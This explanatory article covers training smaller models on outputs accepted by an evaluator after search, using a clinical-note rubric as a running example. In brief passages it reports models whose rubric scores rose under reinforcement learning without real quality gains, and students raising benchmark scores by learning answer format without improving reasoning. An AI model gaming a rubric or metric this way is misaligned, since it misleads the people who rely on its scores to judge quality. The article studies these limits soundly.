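# Training a smaller model on outputs found by search against an evaluator, and the limits of what it learns

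## The parts of the method and the four scores to compare

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and a single attempt at a demanding task often gets something wrong. The model can instead try repeatedly, or rewrite its own work, until an automatic check accepts the result. This search can take many times the computation of one attempt. To avoid repeating it for every task, developers can run the search once, collect the accepted outputs and train a second model, usually a smaller one, to write such outputs on the first try. Researchers call this *amortisation*, and versions of it include expert iteration, rejection-sampling fine-tuning and iterative supervised fine-tuning. How much of the search's advantage the smaller model keeps has to be measured, and people often misunderstand each other's claims about it because they compare the trained model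 with different things.

### One transcript, from first draft to training example

Suppose a clinic wants a model that reads the transcript of a conversation between a doctor and a patient and writes the note for the patient's record. Its physicians list ten criteria for a good note. For example, the note must state the main complaint, record every allergy the patient mentions, give each drug with its dose, put the follow-up date in the plan, and contain nothing the transcript does not support. Nobody has a collection of notes that meet all ten criteria, so the model has no good examples to copy. Baseten's *Iterative SFT (iSFT)* (2025), a write-up from a company that hosts AI models, covers similar real cases, dental notes and emergency-department notes, with graders that took several weeks of work with domain experts.

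The physicians' list is a *rubric*. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, write a rubric as a set of pairs $(c_i, w_i)$, each a criterion with a weight. A short program can check some criteria, such as a word limit; others, such as tone or depth of reasoning, need a language model to read the text. If $b_i$ is 1 when the output meets criterion $i$ and 0 when it does not, the score is

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i b_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

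and a note that meets all ten criteria scores 1.

The *evaluator* is whatever scores the outputs. It may be a test suite for code or a proof checker for mathematics. It may also be a reward model, a network that developers train on human comparisons to give any output a single number. A language model used as an evaluator is called a *judge*, and most of the clinical rubric needs one.

In an example transcript, a patient with a sore throat mentions, while talking about a holiday, that penicillin once gave her hives. The *teacher*, the model that writes the candidates, produces a draft. The judge passes it on nine criteria and fails it on the tenth because it omits the allergy. The teacher revises the draft using that comment, but the second version, which includes the allergy, leaves out the follow-up date. The third version meets all ten criteria. A different procedure would discard each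 failed draft and sample a new one. Both procedures are forms of *search*, and the third version is a *gold output*, meaning only that the evaluator accepts it on every stated criterion. It may still be wrong. The transcript and the third version go into the training set as a pair, without the two failed drafts or the judge's comments. When no candidate passes, Li and colleagues discard the query.

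The *student* then trains on thousands of these pairs by *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which adjusts its parameters to raise the probability of the gold note $y^*$ given the transcript $x$, token by token. The quantity it minimises is

$$-\sum_t \log p(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t}).$$

Lambert explains in *Lecture 2* of a course on post-training that usually only the response tokens count towards this loss, so the model learns to write responses rather than prompts. Baseten used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large Google model, as teacher and judge, and Qwen3-32B, a smaller open-weight model, as the student. After training, the student reads a new transcript and writes one note, without a judge or a second draft.

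### Two meanings of distillation

Engineers often call all of this *distillation*, but Lambert's *Lecture 7* distinguishes two senses of the word. In the technical sense, which dates from 2015 work by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, the student learns to match the teacher's full probability distribution over the next token. If the teacher puts 90% on "penicillin" and 6% on "amoxicillin" after the words "allergic to", the student trains on both numbers. With $q$ for the teacher's probabilities and $p$ for the student's, the loss at each position is $-\sum_k q(k)\log p(k)$, where $k$ ranges over every token in the vocabulary. This method requires access to the teacher's probabilities, and both models must split text into the same tokens, which is part of why it works best within one laboratory's own model family.

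In everyday use, distillation means training on text that a stronger model wrote. The student's target is then only the word "penicillin".

A student could in principle match the teacher's distribution over whole notes, but that would require a sum over exponentially many possible texts. Lambert describes a 2016 approximation that replaces the sum with one high-probability text from the teacher, which leaves exactly the SFT loss above. Training on a teacher's ordinary text is therefore a crude way of copying the teacher's distribution. Training on gold outputs uses the same loss, but the text comes from the distribution left after the evaluator has removed the failures, which can be far from what the teacher writes first.

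### The four scores

Suppose the teacher meets each of the ten criteria 90% of the time, independently. One draft then meets all ten with probability $0.9^{10}$, about 35%. With up to eight independent drafts, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.65^8$, about 97%. Real searches gain less because drafts are not independent. A model that misses an aside once is likely to miss it again. Suppose also that the trained student passes on 60 of 100 transcripts, and that a careful physician would refuse to sign one in nine of the notes the judge accepts and would reject every note the judge rejects. These figures are invented, but the same layout is important for reading any real experiment.

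| Out of 100 transcripts | Judge accepts | Physician would sign |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, single attempt | 35 | 31 |
| Teacher with search | 97 | 86 |
| Student, single attempt | 60 | 53 |

The table's rows show three of the four scores: the teacher's single attempt, the teacher with search, and the student's single attempt. The fourth, true quality, is in the right-hand column, separate from the evaluator's assessment in the middle column.

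In this table, the student scores 53, above the teacher's single attempt at 31 but below the teacher with search at 86. The common claim that a student cannot beat its teacher is therefore true here only if "teacher" includes the search. Baseten's write-up uses both meanings. It warns that in ordinary distillation "you can only ever converge to the performance of the teacher model", and later says that students trained on repaired outputs can outperform the closed models the process began with. The two statements are compatible because the repaired outputs come from a system stronger than Gemini's first draft. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017), which covers board games, defines the teacher more carefully. Its "expert" is the neural network together with its tree search, and the strength of that combined system limits the "apprentice"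 network in each round.

Separating the verdict from true quality needs as much care, because every gold output has a perfect verdict by construction, so the verdict cannot show which gold outputs are bad. In *GraphForge*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) built training data for office-work agents and admitted only work that a judge scored above 0.90. They then tested the judge by deliberately damaging files. Deleting a worksheet that a criterion depended on lowered the score for that criterion by 0.377 on average. Corrupting numbers lowered it by 0.022, hardly more than the 0.016 by which scores on unrelated criteria moved. A wrong dose in a clinical note is much more like a corrupted number than a missing worksheet, so a judge may miss it too.

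The criteria can also be wrong, particularly when a model writes them. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared how well models judge whether a program is correct with how well they write the tests that define correctness. The models judged well, with F1 scores (a combined measure of precision and recall) between 0.74 and 0.90. But the test suites they wrote accepted only 19 to 42% of the correct programs, largely because the suites imposed requirements that weren't in the specification. The models wrote these suites in one pass without extended reasoning. With reasoning switched on, the gap between judging and test-writing shrank from 0.274 to 0.096 for Claude Opus, but GPT-5.1 showed no improvement. A clinic that asked a model for its ten criteria could reject sound notes, and no gold note would be checked for a requirement missing from the list.

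### Why checking can be easier than producing

Search against an evaluator only helps if the evaluator can pick out outputs better than the teacher's average. We can reasonably expect this because the judge of a clinical note can check one criterion at a time, while the teacher has to get all ten right in the same text. To check the allergy, for example, the judge only has to compare the transcript with the note. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) make the general point with complexity theory in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. They show that finding the single most probable response under a language model is NP-hard in the worst case (no known algorithm does it efficiently), while computing the probability of a given response is easy. In their account, fine-tuning on the best of many samples trains the model to produce such responses without repeating the search.

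Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the intuition into something one can measure. Let $J(f)$ be the average true quality of a single output from a generator $f$. A verifier $g$ gives each output a score $\hat u_g$, and a weighting rule $w$ turns scores into weights; in rejection sampling the weight is 1 above a threshold and 0 below it. Write $f[w(\hat u_g)]$ for the generator's outputs after this reweighting. The *generation-verification gap* is

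$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g) = J(f[w(\hat u_g)]) - J(f).$$

In the table, this is the true quality of the teacher with search minus the true quality of the teacher's single attempt, which is 86 minus 31, or 55 points. The definition covers filtering, where the search can only choose among outputs the generator already writes. The same subtraction still makes sense for revision, which can also produce new text.

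If the student's quality lies within $\varepsilon$ of the filtered outputs' quality, it follows that

$$J(\text{student}) - J(\text{teacher}) \ge \mathrm{gap} - \varepsilon.$$

The hypothetical student scores 33 points below its training data, so it keeps 22 of the 55 points. Song and colleagues mostly used the same model as teacher and student, so they could treat $\varepsilon$ as small, but it may not be small when the student is much smaller than its teacher. The error can also have the opposite sign. Two of their models scored higher after training than the filtered outputs they were trained on. Song and colleagues traced this to the models learning the required answer format, which raised their benchmark scores without improving their reasoning.

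The researchers measured the gap by drawing 128 responses per question and filtering them by the model's own scores. On grade-school mathematics, medium and large models had a positive gap when they reasoned before scoring. Several small models, including Llama-2 7B, had no positive gap under nearly every verification method, even though they got a fair number of answers right. When the generator and verifier were separate models, the gap grew with the size of the verifier and shrank as the generator got bigger, since a strong generator's mistakes are harder to spot.

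Some tasks showed little or no gap. On Natural Questions, a set of trivia questions, Qwen-2 models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters answered between 14% and 41% correctly, and filtering added less than one point at every size. Presumably a model that does not know a fact cannot check it either. The results on four-by-four Sudoku were odder, because a filled grid is very simple to check, though the model still has to be able to do it. The 7-billion model solved 2% of the puzzles and gained nothing from filtering, while the 72-billion model solved 9% and gained 17 points.

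*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) qualifies the trivia result. Davidson and colleagues distinguish factual gaps from computational ones (puzzles, proofs) and aesthetic ones (prose, art), and examine how factual gaps arise. They fine-tuned models from four families on invented facts, such as the cure for a nonexistent disease, and tested them after every pass through the data. Models learned to verify a fact before they could produce it, and the gap then narrowed as both abilities levelled off. With too little data, neither ability appeared. Whether a factual gap exists therefore depends on how often the training data covered the fact. Some of the disagreement with Song and colleagues may also come from the test, because a model can probably reject a wrong answer supplied to it more easily than one it produced itself.

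In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) had small Qwen3 models choose the best of several of their own stories. With two or more drafts to choose from, the chosen story beat a single draft more than half the time, and the advantage grew with the number of drafts. However, GPT-5.2 judged the stories' "true quality", so the result shows only that a weak judge agreed with a strong one. Verdict and quality diverged when the researchers trained a model by reinforcement learning against a fixed rubric. Its rubric score rose nearly to the maximum, but its win rate against the original model did not consistently improve.

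Clinical notes probably mix these cases. Checking an allergy against the transcript should show a large gap, but checking that the assessment is medically sensible requires knowledge the judge may not have.

### From board games to rubrics

The idea came to language models from games. In 2017 Anthony and colleagues trained a fast network to imitate a slow tree search in the board game Hex, then used the better network to guide the next search. They called the loop expert iteration. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) cited that work as an inspiration in *STaR*, which used an answer key as the evaluator. Their model wrote out reasoning for questions with known answers, kept the reasoning that reached the right answer, trained on it and repeated. Later in 2022 Anthropic's Constitutional AI used written principles instead of an answer key. As Lambert describes it, the model revised its own responses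 against one principle after another and then trained on the final revision. Rubrics made such principles specific to each prompt. *DR Tulu* (2025), a project on research agents, kept long-form samples for one fine-tuning stage only if they scored above 0.6 on both rubric coverage and citation precision. In early 2026 Li and colleagues selected 30,000 examples by rubric. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that in software engineering, choosing training examples by rubric worked significantly better than choosing them by final test score alone. Later in 2026 Su and colleagues trained a model first on a teacher's accepted work and then on the student's own, keeping the best of four attempts if it scored above 0.95, which left 462 examples from 2,000 queries. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert describes text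 from a stronger model mainly as a way to start the SFT stage, followed by a long process of generating and filtering more data. He adds that the best teacher is often a smaller model than one would guess.

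## Search procedures that find an output meeting every criterion

Most of the computation in search comes from requiring one output to meet every criterion. Suppose the clinic has a weaker teacher than before, one that meets each of the ten criteria 70% of the time, independently. Its average draft meets seven criteria, but only $0.7^{10}$ of its drafts, about 2.8% or one in 35, meet all ten. The common search procedures differ mainly in what they do with the drafts that fail. Rejection sampling discards them, best-of-N ranks them, a revision loop repairs one of them, and tree and evolutionary searches build on the more promising ones.

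### Rejection sampling

The inputs are a prompt, a teacher, an evaluator and a limit on attempts.

1. Sample a draft from the teacher. The temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is, has to be above zero, or every draft would be the same.
2. Check the draft with the evaluator.
3. If it passes, save the prompt and the draft as a training pair and stop.
4. If it fails, discard it and return to step 1. On reaching the limit, drop the prompt.

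If one draft passes with probability $p$, the search needs $1/p$ drafts on average, and it succeeds within $N$ drafts with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. When $p$ is 2.8%, a search of eight drafts succeeds only about a fifth of the time, and a 95% chance of success takes about 105 drafts. The judge also has to evaluate every draft.

In *Governance Records as Supervision*, Salas (2026) ran this procedure on 32 planning puzzles about rearranging blocks. Qwen3-14B had up to eight attempts at each puzzle, and a plan-checking program accepted or rejected each one. The model solved 13 puzzles on the first attempt and 24 within eight. It never solved the other eight, which took 64 of the 118 calls to the model. If every puzzle had been equally hard, eight attempts at the first-attempt success rate of 41% would have solved nearly all 32.

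### Best-of-N and RubricHub

Best-of-N needs an evaluator that gives a score, and a fixed number of drafts $N$.

1. Sample $N$ drafts for the prompt.
2. Score all of them.
3. Keep the one with the highest score. When building a training set, drop the prompt if even this score is below a threshold.

Choosing the best of $N$ drafts requires generating and evaluating all $N$ for every prompt, even when the first is perfect, and the chosen draft may still fail some criteria. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Lambert calls this procedure rejection sampling whenever training follows, and reserves "best-of-N" for choosing an answer at the time of use. Lambert suggests 10 to 30 or more completions per prompt, at a temperature between 0.7 and 1.0, but notes that the literature documents the practical choices poorly, including which prompts to use and how to select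 the reward model.

To build RubricHub, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write six answers to each prompt and kept the best one if it scored above 0.6. An accepted answer could therefore miss criteria carrying almost 40% of the weight, so many of the 30,000 examples do not meet every criterion. A stricter threshold would presumably have left very little data, because medical and writing prompts have more than 30 criteria on average, and Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, averages only about 0.6.

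The rubrics are designed to be hard to satisfy. Several models propose criteria based on a sample answer, and a later step merges their lists. A model is then given two of the best answers and adds criteria that separate an exceptional answer from an excellent one.

Li and colleagues also varied the number of drafts. Going from 1 to 12 raised the average score of the selected answers from 63.5 to 79.5. Students trained on those answers improved from 43.6 to 48.8 on HealthBench, a benchmark that grades medical answers against rubrics. A large improvement in the data therefore produced a modest one in the student, although the two scores come from different prompts, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much was lost in training. In the main experiment, fine-tuning on the selected answers raised the untuned Qwen3-14B's HealthBench score from 22.8 to 44.4, and reinforcement learning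 against the rubrics then raised it to 69.3.

### The revision loop and iterative SFT

Charles O'Neill's iterative SFT, which Baseten published in October 2025, repairs failed drafts. It takes a set of prompts, a teacher and a grader that can explain its verdicts.

1. Take a prompt and have the teacher write an output $y_0$.
2. Grade $y_0$. If it fails, the grader also writes down why, for example that the format is invalid or that the reasoning skips a step.
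3. Give the teacher this feedback, have it write a new version $y_1$, and grade that. Repeat with $y_2$, $y_3$ and so on.
4. Stop when the grader finds a version fully correct, and save the prompt with that version alone.
5. After doing this for the whole set of prompts, train the student on the saved pairs with ordinary SFT.

The published steps set no limit on the number of refinement rounds, though O'Neill reports that one or two were usually enough. The steps start from "the current model", which suggests that the student's own drafts are refined. In the experiments, however, Gemini did all the writing, grading and refining, and the student was not used until step 5.

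To see why the loop can be so cheap, suppose each revision repairs a failed criterion with probability 0.7 and breaks nothing. A criterion is still unmet after $t$ versions with probability $0.3^t$, so all ten are met with probability

$$(1-0.3^t)^{10}.$$

The probability of meeting every criterion is 2.8% for the first version, 39% for the second and 76% for the third. The loop needs 2.9 versions on average, against 35 drafts for rejection sampling. With twenty criteria, it needs about 3.5 versions, against about 1,250 drafts. The loop needs fewer because it can fix the criteria a few at a time, while rejection sampling has to meet them all in a single draft. Each version takes more compute than a fresh draft, because the teacher has to read the previous version and the criticism. Every extra round also gives the judge another chance to accept a bad note by mistake.

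### Repairs that break other criteria

In practice, a revision that fixes one problem can break a criterion the text already met. In the clinical note, adding the penicillin allergy might push the text over a word limit. *Instruction Capacity* (2026), a study of how models behave as instructions accumulate, notes more generally that all the requirements apply to one text, so each new one leaves fewer answers that can satisfy them all.

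Suppose a revision still repairs a failed criterion 70% of the time but also breaks each met criterion with a fixed probability. The table shows the share of prompts for which the loop has found an accepted note by each version.

| Chance of breaking a met criterion | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3% | 39% | 76% |
| 5% | 3% | 27% | 54% |
| 30% | 3% | 6% | 8% |

If a revision has a 30% chance of breaking each criterion the old version met, the new version meets each criterion with probability 0.7 whether or not the old version did, just like a fresh draft. The loop is then equivalent to rejection sampling but uses more compute. In this model, the loop's only advantage is that it can preserve what the old version got right.

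*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models can revise a text until it meets every criterion. The tasks set requirements such as an exact word count and certain phrases. The evaluators were programs that correctly reported every remaining violation after each version, which ruled out incorrect feedback as a cause of failure. Nineteen models had up to eight revisions per task, and their average success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

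Size did not reliably predict performance among the smaller models. Llama 3.1 8B reached 75.8%, while Qwen3 32B reached only 56.0%. When Jiang and colleagues gave different models identical drafts to repair, Llama scored 42 to 77 points higher than three others of similar or somewhat larger size, and it repaired their drafts more successfully than its own. A developer could therefore reasonably use one model to draft and another to revise, chosen for its measured repair rate.

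Between 79% and 90% of failed loops, depending on the type of task, repeated an earlier draft character for character. Loops that had repeated a draft by the fourth revision were much less likely to succeed later, even after adjusting for how far the draft was from its target. Deleting the earlier conversation helped two models escape the repetition far more often, but raised their final success rates by only 11 and 5 points.

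This suggests abandoning a draft once it stops changing and starting again from a new one, a rule that O'Neill's steps lack. *Adaptive Replay Refinement* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) applied this rule to mathematics problems. The model revised without outside feedback, and 49% of first revisions left the draft unchanged. The method solved 84.6% of the problems in MATH500, a set of competition questions, with restarts and 81.5% without them. Even with a better evaluator, most of the benefit seems to come early. *AgentV-RL* (2026), which trained a model to criticise mathematical solutions, found the largest gains in the first one or two rounds.

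### Prompts that never pass

The calculations so far assume that every transcript is equally hard. *ComplexIF* (2026), a benchmark of tasks with several constraints each, tested this assumption on 14 models. If a model satisfies single constraints at a rate $q$ and the constraints are independent, it should pass a task with $k$ constraints at a rate $q^k$. The models' actual pass rates were 3 points higher than this with two constraints and 6 points higher with three. *ComplexIF* attributes the gap to difficulty shared across the whole task, which makes a model that misses one constraint tend to miss the others too.

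*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) reports a much larger departure from independence. Pooled over 15 models, outputs met each of eight constraints 40.7% of the time and all eight together 5.7% of the time. The paper explains the low joint rate as the product of the separate rates, but $0.407^8$ is less than 0.1%. The successes must be clustered, presumably in the stronger models and the easier prompts.

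Clustering raises the average success rate of search but skews the training set toward easy transcripts. Suppose the teacher meets each criterion 90% of the time on half of the clinic's transcripts and 50% of the time on the other half, so the average is still 70%. With eight drafts per transcript, rejection sampling finds a passing note for 97% of the easy half and 0.8% of the hard half. More than 99% of the training set then comes from easy transcripts, although the student will see both kinds equally often.

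One remedy is to make more attempts at hard prompts. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) did this for mathematics, using 2, 10 or 100 attempts depending on difficulty. A hundred attempts would raise the success rate on the clinic's hard transcripts to about 9%, which would still leave most of them out. Selection can also worsen the bias toward easy prompts. Lambert points out that choosing the highest-scoring outputs across the whole set, instead of the best output for each prompt, can give an easy prompt two examples and a hard one none.

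Some prompts fail because the criteria conflict. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) tested all 231 pairs from a set of instructions and found 15 that no text could satisfy, such as valid JSON (a strict data format) with markdown headers. About 12% of the remaining pairs failed far more often than the rates for each instruction alone predicted. A search drops impossible and hard prompts alike, so it helps to read a sample of the prompts that never passed before running more attempts.

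### Tree and evolutionary search

If the evaluator can assess partial outputs, a search can use it before a draft is complete. One such method is tree search, which Anthony and colleagues used for the board game Hex. A rough version for text takes as inputs a prompt, a teacher, an evaluator for partial outputs and the number $w$ of partial outputs to keep.

1. Sample several openings, such as the first section of a note or the first step of a proof.
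2. Score them and keep the best $w$.
3. Sample several continuations of each one, score the results, and again keep the best $w$.
4. Repeat until the outputs are complete, then accept one that passes the full check. If none does, go back to an earlier branch or drop the prompt.

With $b$ continuations for each partial output and $d$ steps, the search generates about $w \times b \times d$ short pieces of text and evaluates each one. Checking partial outputs can greatly reduce how much text the teacher writes. Suppose the clinical note had ten sections, each criterion concerned only one section, and the judge could check each section as soon as the teacher finished it. The teacher would write each section 1.4 times on average, or about 1.4 notes' worth of text instead of 35. But some criteria, such as a word limit or a requirement that the note contain no contradictions, apply to the whole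 text, so a partial note may look fine and have no acceptable ending.

The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts search that keeps several partial attempts with revision, which concentrates on repairing one. A mistaken assumption can remain after several rounds of repair, even as the wording around it improves. A search with several attempts can avoid that mistake if at least one of them does not share it.

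Evolutionary search keeps a population of complete outputs and alters them. It needs an evaluator that gives graded scores, so that an output that meets nine criteria ranks above one that meets six.

1. Sample an initial population and score it.
2. Choose one or more parents, favouring high scores but keeping some variety.
3. Ask the teacher to change a parent or combine two of them.
4. Score the new output and let it replace a weaker member of the population.
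5. Return to step 2 until an output passes or the budget runs out.

Each new output requires one generation and one evaluation. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) searches for computer programs this way, using automatic tests as the evaluator. A long search makes sense for a single valuable algorithm but is harder to justify for each of 30,000 training prompts. A revision loop is nearly the same procedure with a population of one.

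### Self-Refine, Constitutional AI and deliberative alignment

Three well-known methods resemble iterative SFT but differ in who does the checking and when the writer learns the criteria.

Self-Refine (2023) uses one model to draft an output, critique it and rewrite it. It involves no training, and no outside evaluator has to accept the result. Three rounds of critique and rewriting take seven calls to the model: one draft, three critiques and three rewrites.

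In the supervised stage of Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022), a model already trained to be helpful answered prompts designed to elicit harmful responses. It then criticised its answer against a principle drawn at random from a short written list, and revised the answer accordingly. After several rounds of this, the researchers fine-tuned a model on the revised answers, together with ordinary helpful ones. They fixed the number of rounds in advance and didn't check that the final answer satisfied every principle. O'Neill's loop, by contrast, saves an output only once the grader accepts it on every criterion.

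In its work on deliberative alignment (2024), OpenAI gave a reasoning model (one that writes out its thinking before answering) the relevant text of a safety policy along with each prompt, before the model drafted anything. The model wrote reasoning that referred to the policy, then an answer, and a judge that also had the policy filtered the results. OpenAI then removed the policy from the prompts and trained on the remaining examples, so that the model would learn to recall the rules itself. A stage of reinforcement learning followed. The student in this method trains on reasoning as well as the final text, unlike the clinic's student, which trains only on the finished note.

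The clinic could do the same by showing the teacher all ten criteria and then leaving them out of the training pair. If this raised the rate for each criterion from 70% to 90%, rejection sampling would need about three drafts per accepted note instead of 35.

### Putting the rubric in the prompt

In *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model gains from seeing the rubric. They gave four Qwen models medical and science questions from RubricHub, with and without each question's rubric. Without any search, seeing the rubric raised scores by 43 to 46 points in medicine and by 31 to 35 in science. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, went from 27 to 71 on the medical questions, well above the 48 that an 8-billion-parameter model scored without the rubric. An average score of 71 is still far from meeting every criterion, so a developer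 who wants outputs that meet them all would have to filter or revise.

For a fixed rubric like the clinic's, this is also the baseline to beat at the time of use, since the ten criteria could go into every prompt the student receives. RubricHub's rubrics are specific to each question, and nobody has one for a question that a user has just asked. Rezaei and colleagues therefore tried to train the benefit into the model, without a judge and without gold outputs:

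1. Make two copies of a model. One is the student, and the other stays frozen as the teacher.
2. Have the student answer a question without the rubric.
3. Show the teacher the question, the rubric and the student's answer so far, and record its probabilities for the next token at every position.
4. Adjust the student so that its own probabilities move closer to the teacher's.
5. Repeat for the rest of the questions, passing through the data five times.

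This is distillation in the technical sense, because the targets are whole distributions, and the student learns from text it wrote itself. The average gain on RubricHub's questions was 8.8 points in medicine and 3.5 in science. Rezaei and colleagues estimate that these gains were about 20% and 11% of those from putting the rubric in the prompt. The percentages are rough because the untrained models scored differently in the two measurements. For instance, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 33.0 on medicine in one and 25.1 in the other.

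Reinforcement learning with GPT-4o mini as judge gave gains similar to those from self-distillation, but needed about a million judge calls for the medical questions alone. With a stronger judge, reinforcement learning scored higher than self-distillation in science, 39.2 to 35.9.

In another experiment relevant to gold outputs, Rezaei and colleagues replaced the rubric in the teacher's prompt with an answer that the model had written while looking at the rubric. For two models, the student then peaked 2 to 3 points lower than with the rubric. Their explanation is that a single answer may omit some criteria and has incidental features of style, while the rubric lists every criterion.

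### Whether revision reaches outputs that sampling cannot

Baseten's write-up describes rejection sampling as "limited to whatever your base model can already produce", whereas revision can add corrections that sampling would struggle to find. Taken literally, that limit doesn't distinguish the two methods, because ordinary sampling gives every possible text some probability, however small. A testable version of the claim is that revision finds acceptable outputs for more prompts on the same budget.

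When the model has only its own criticism to work with, the evidence favors repeated sampling over revision. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, compared Self-Refine and other methods with repeated sampling on two sets of mathematics questions, using the same number of tokens. None of the methods reliably beat taking the most common answer among independent attempts. At 7 billion parameters, Self-Refine and a method that retries after reflecting on its mistakes were still 3.6 to 10.1 points behind. Bilal and colleagues found that sampling with a vote, at equal computation, matched their revision method on three of five mathematics benchmarks and beat it by up to 7.3 points on the other two. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) tested up to five rounds of self-revision and found no further gains after the first. These results apply only partly to the clinic, because it has a judge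 and can't take a majority vote among notes.

Results differ when revision is guided by an outside checker. *OProver* (2026) is a system that writes formal proofs and receives error messages from a proof checker. Its developers fixed the total number of attempts and varied how they divided it between many short chains of revision and a few long ones. On most benchmarks, performance improved as the chains grew longer, up to 16 rounds. On PutnamBench, the hardest, the best length was about 8, probably because it is better to try more chains when each is likely to fail. This is good evidence that revision can make better use of a fixed number of attempts than sampling can, at least when the system is built to work with error messages and the checker makes no mistakes.

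Salas tested the value of specific feedback more directly, on 32 artificial scheduling tasks with up to 32 attempts each. Retries with a generic failure message solved 12 tasks, and retries that named the failed checks solved 16, leaving half unsolved. With so few tasks, the difference could easily be chance ($p = 0.34$).

Baseten reports no comparison between its loop and rejection sampling. Its students scored higher than students trained on Gemini's unrevised notes, but rejection-sampled notes would also have been better than unrevised ones. A judge's comments also reveal the criteria to the writer, so some of the apparent benefit of revision may come from seeing the rubric, which Rezaei and colleagues found to have a very large benefit. A fair test would show the teacher the rubric before the first draft in both searches, give both the same number of tokens, and count the prompts for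 which each finds an acceptable note.

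## What the evaluator adds to the accepted outputs

The student trains on thousands of accepted notes, so what it learns depends on how often each kind appears. These frequencies are easiest to work out for rejection sampling, where the evaluator can only keep or discard what the teacher writes.

### The teacher's distribution without the failures

Let $\pi(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the teacher writes output $y$ for prompt $x$, and let $A(x)$ be the set of outputs the evaluator accepts. The acceptance rate $a(x)$ is the total probability of that set. Accepted outputs then follow the distribution

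$$\pi_A(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} \pi(y \mid x)/a(x) & \text{if } y \in A(x) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose that for one transcript the teacher writes one of three notes. It writes a note that omits the penicillin allergy with probability 0.90, a good note in full sentences with probability 0.08, and an equally good note in bullet points with probability 0.02. The evaluator accepts only the two good notes, so the acceptance rate is 0.10. Dividing their probabilities by this rate gives their shares of the accepted outputs, 0.8 and 0.2. The evaluator removes the bad note, but the 4 to 1 ratio between the good ones comes entirely from the teacher. If the evaluator accepted a bad note by mistake, the same rescaling would raise that note's probability too.

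The limit on attempts affects only which transcripts enter the training set, not these numbers. When a search succeeds, the first accepted note is in full sentences 80% of the time, no matter how many drafts came before it.

With enough data, the SFT loss is lowest when the student's distribution equals $\pi_A$. The standard measure of how far a distribution $q$ lies from another distribution $r$ is the KL divergence,

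$$D(q \,\|\, r) = \sum_y q(y) \log_2 \frac{q(y)}{r(y)},$$

which is in bits when the logarithm has base 2. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, point out that $\pi_A$ is the closest distribution to the original model's among all those that produce only accepted outputs. In the example, both good notes become ten times as likely, so the divergence from the teacher is $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits. An even split between the good notes would be 3.64 bits away. For rejection sampling in general, the divergence is $\log_2(1/a)$.

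### When reinforcement learning has the same target

Baseten's *Upweight the strategy, not the tokens* (2025) gives a different target for iterative SFT, a uniform distribution over all acceptable outputs. In the example, that would give each good note a probability of 0.5. Rejection sampling doesn't produce this split, and revision generally won't either, because its frequencies depend on how the teacher rewrites its drafts. A uniform target also may not be desirable. The number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, so unless the rubric penalised length, nearly all acceptable notes would be about as long as the system allowed.

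Baseten adds that with unlimited data and compute, iterative SFT converges to the same distribution as reinforcement learning with a binary reward. In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model writes an output, receives 1 if the evaluator accepts it and 0 if not, and becomes more likely to write the outputs that earned a 1. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) prove in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that this reward doesn't determine how a model should divide its probability among accepted outputs. For two accepted outputs, splits of 0.5/0.5, 0.8/0.2 and 1/0 all earn the maximum average reward.

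Lochab and colleagues argue that, in practice, training drifts toward 1/0. The model samples its more probable solutions more often, so training reinforces them more often and makes them even more probable. If the model draws $K$ samples per prompt, a solution with probability far below $1/K$ will usually not appear, and so receives no reinforcement. In a small simulation where they could track every probability, most of the probability mass ended up on the correct answer that had been most likely at the start.

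The optimum does approach the uniform split if the reward includes a bonus for entropy (for spreading probability widely), with no penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the bonus shrinks toward zero. The split is optimal only in that limit because any fixed bonus leaves a little probability on rejected outputs.

A common alternative is to subtract a penalty, $\beta$ times the divergence from the starting model. If that model has distribution $\pi$, the optimum is

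$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi(y \mid x)\, e^{v(y)/\beta},$$

where $v(y)$ is 1 for an accepted output and 0 for a rejected one. Both good notes gain by the same factor, so the 4 to 1 ratio survives. The bad note's probability falls from 0.90 to about 0.06 when $\beta$ is 0.2 and to about 0.0004 when $\beta$ is 0.1. As $\beta$ approaches zero, Kruszewski and colleagues show, the optimum converges to $\pi_A$. At exactly zero the penalty disappears, and every split is again equally good.

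SFT on rejection-sampled outputs therefore has the same target as reinforcement learning if the reward is binary, the penalty is positive but very small, and the starting model is the teacher. Baseten's experiments don't meet the last condition, because Gemini wrote the notes. Reinforcement learning would have started from the student, Qwen3-32B, and reweighted Qwen's own notes.

Even with the same target, the two methods can produce different models, because no real student matches the target exactly. SFT minimises $D(\pi_A \,\|\, \text{student})$, which becomes large if the student gives some accepted outputs very little probability. Reinforcement learning minimises the divergence in the opposite direction, which mainly penalises a student for writing outputs that the target excludes. A student that rarely or never writes the bullet-point note is therefore penalised only slightly.

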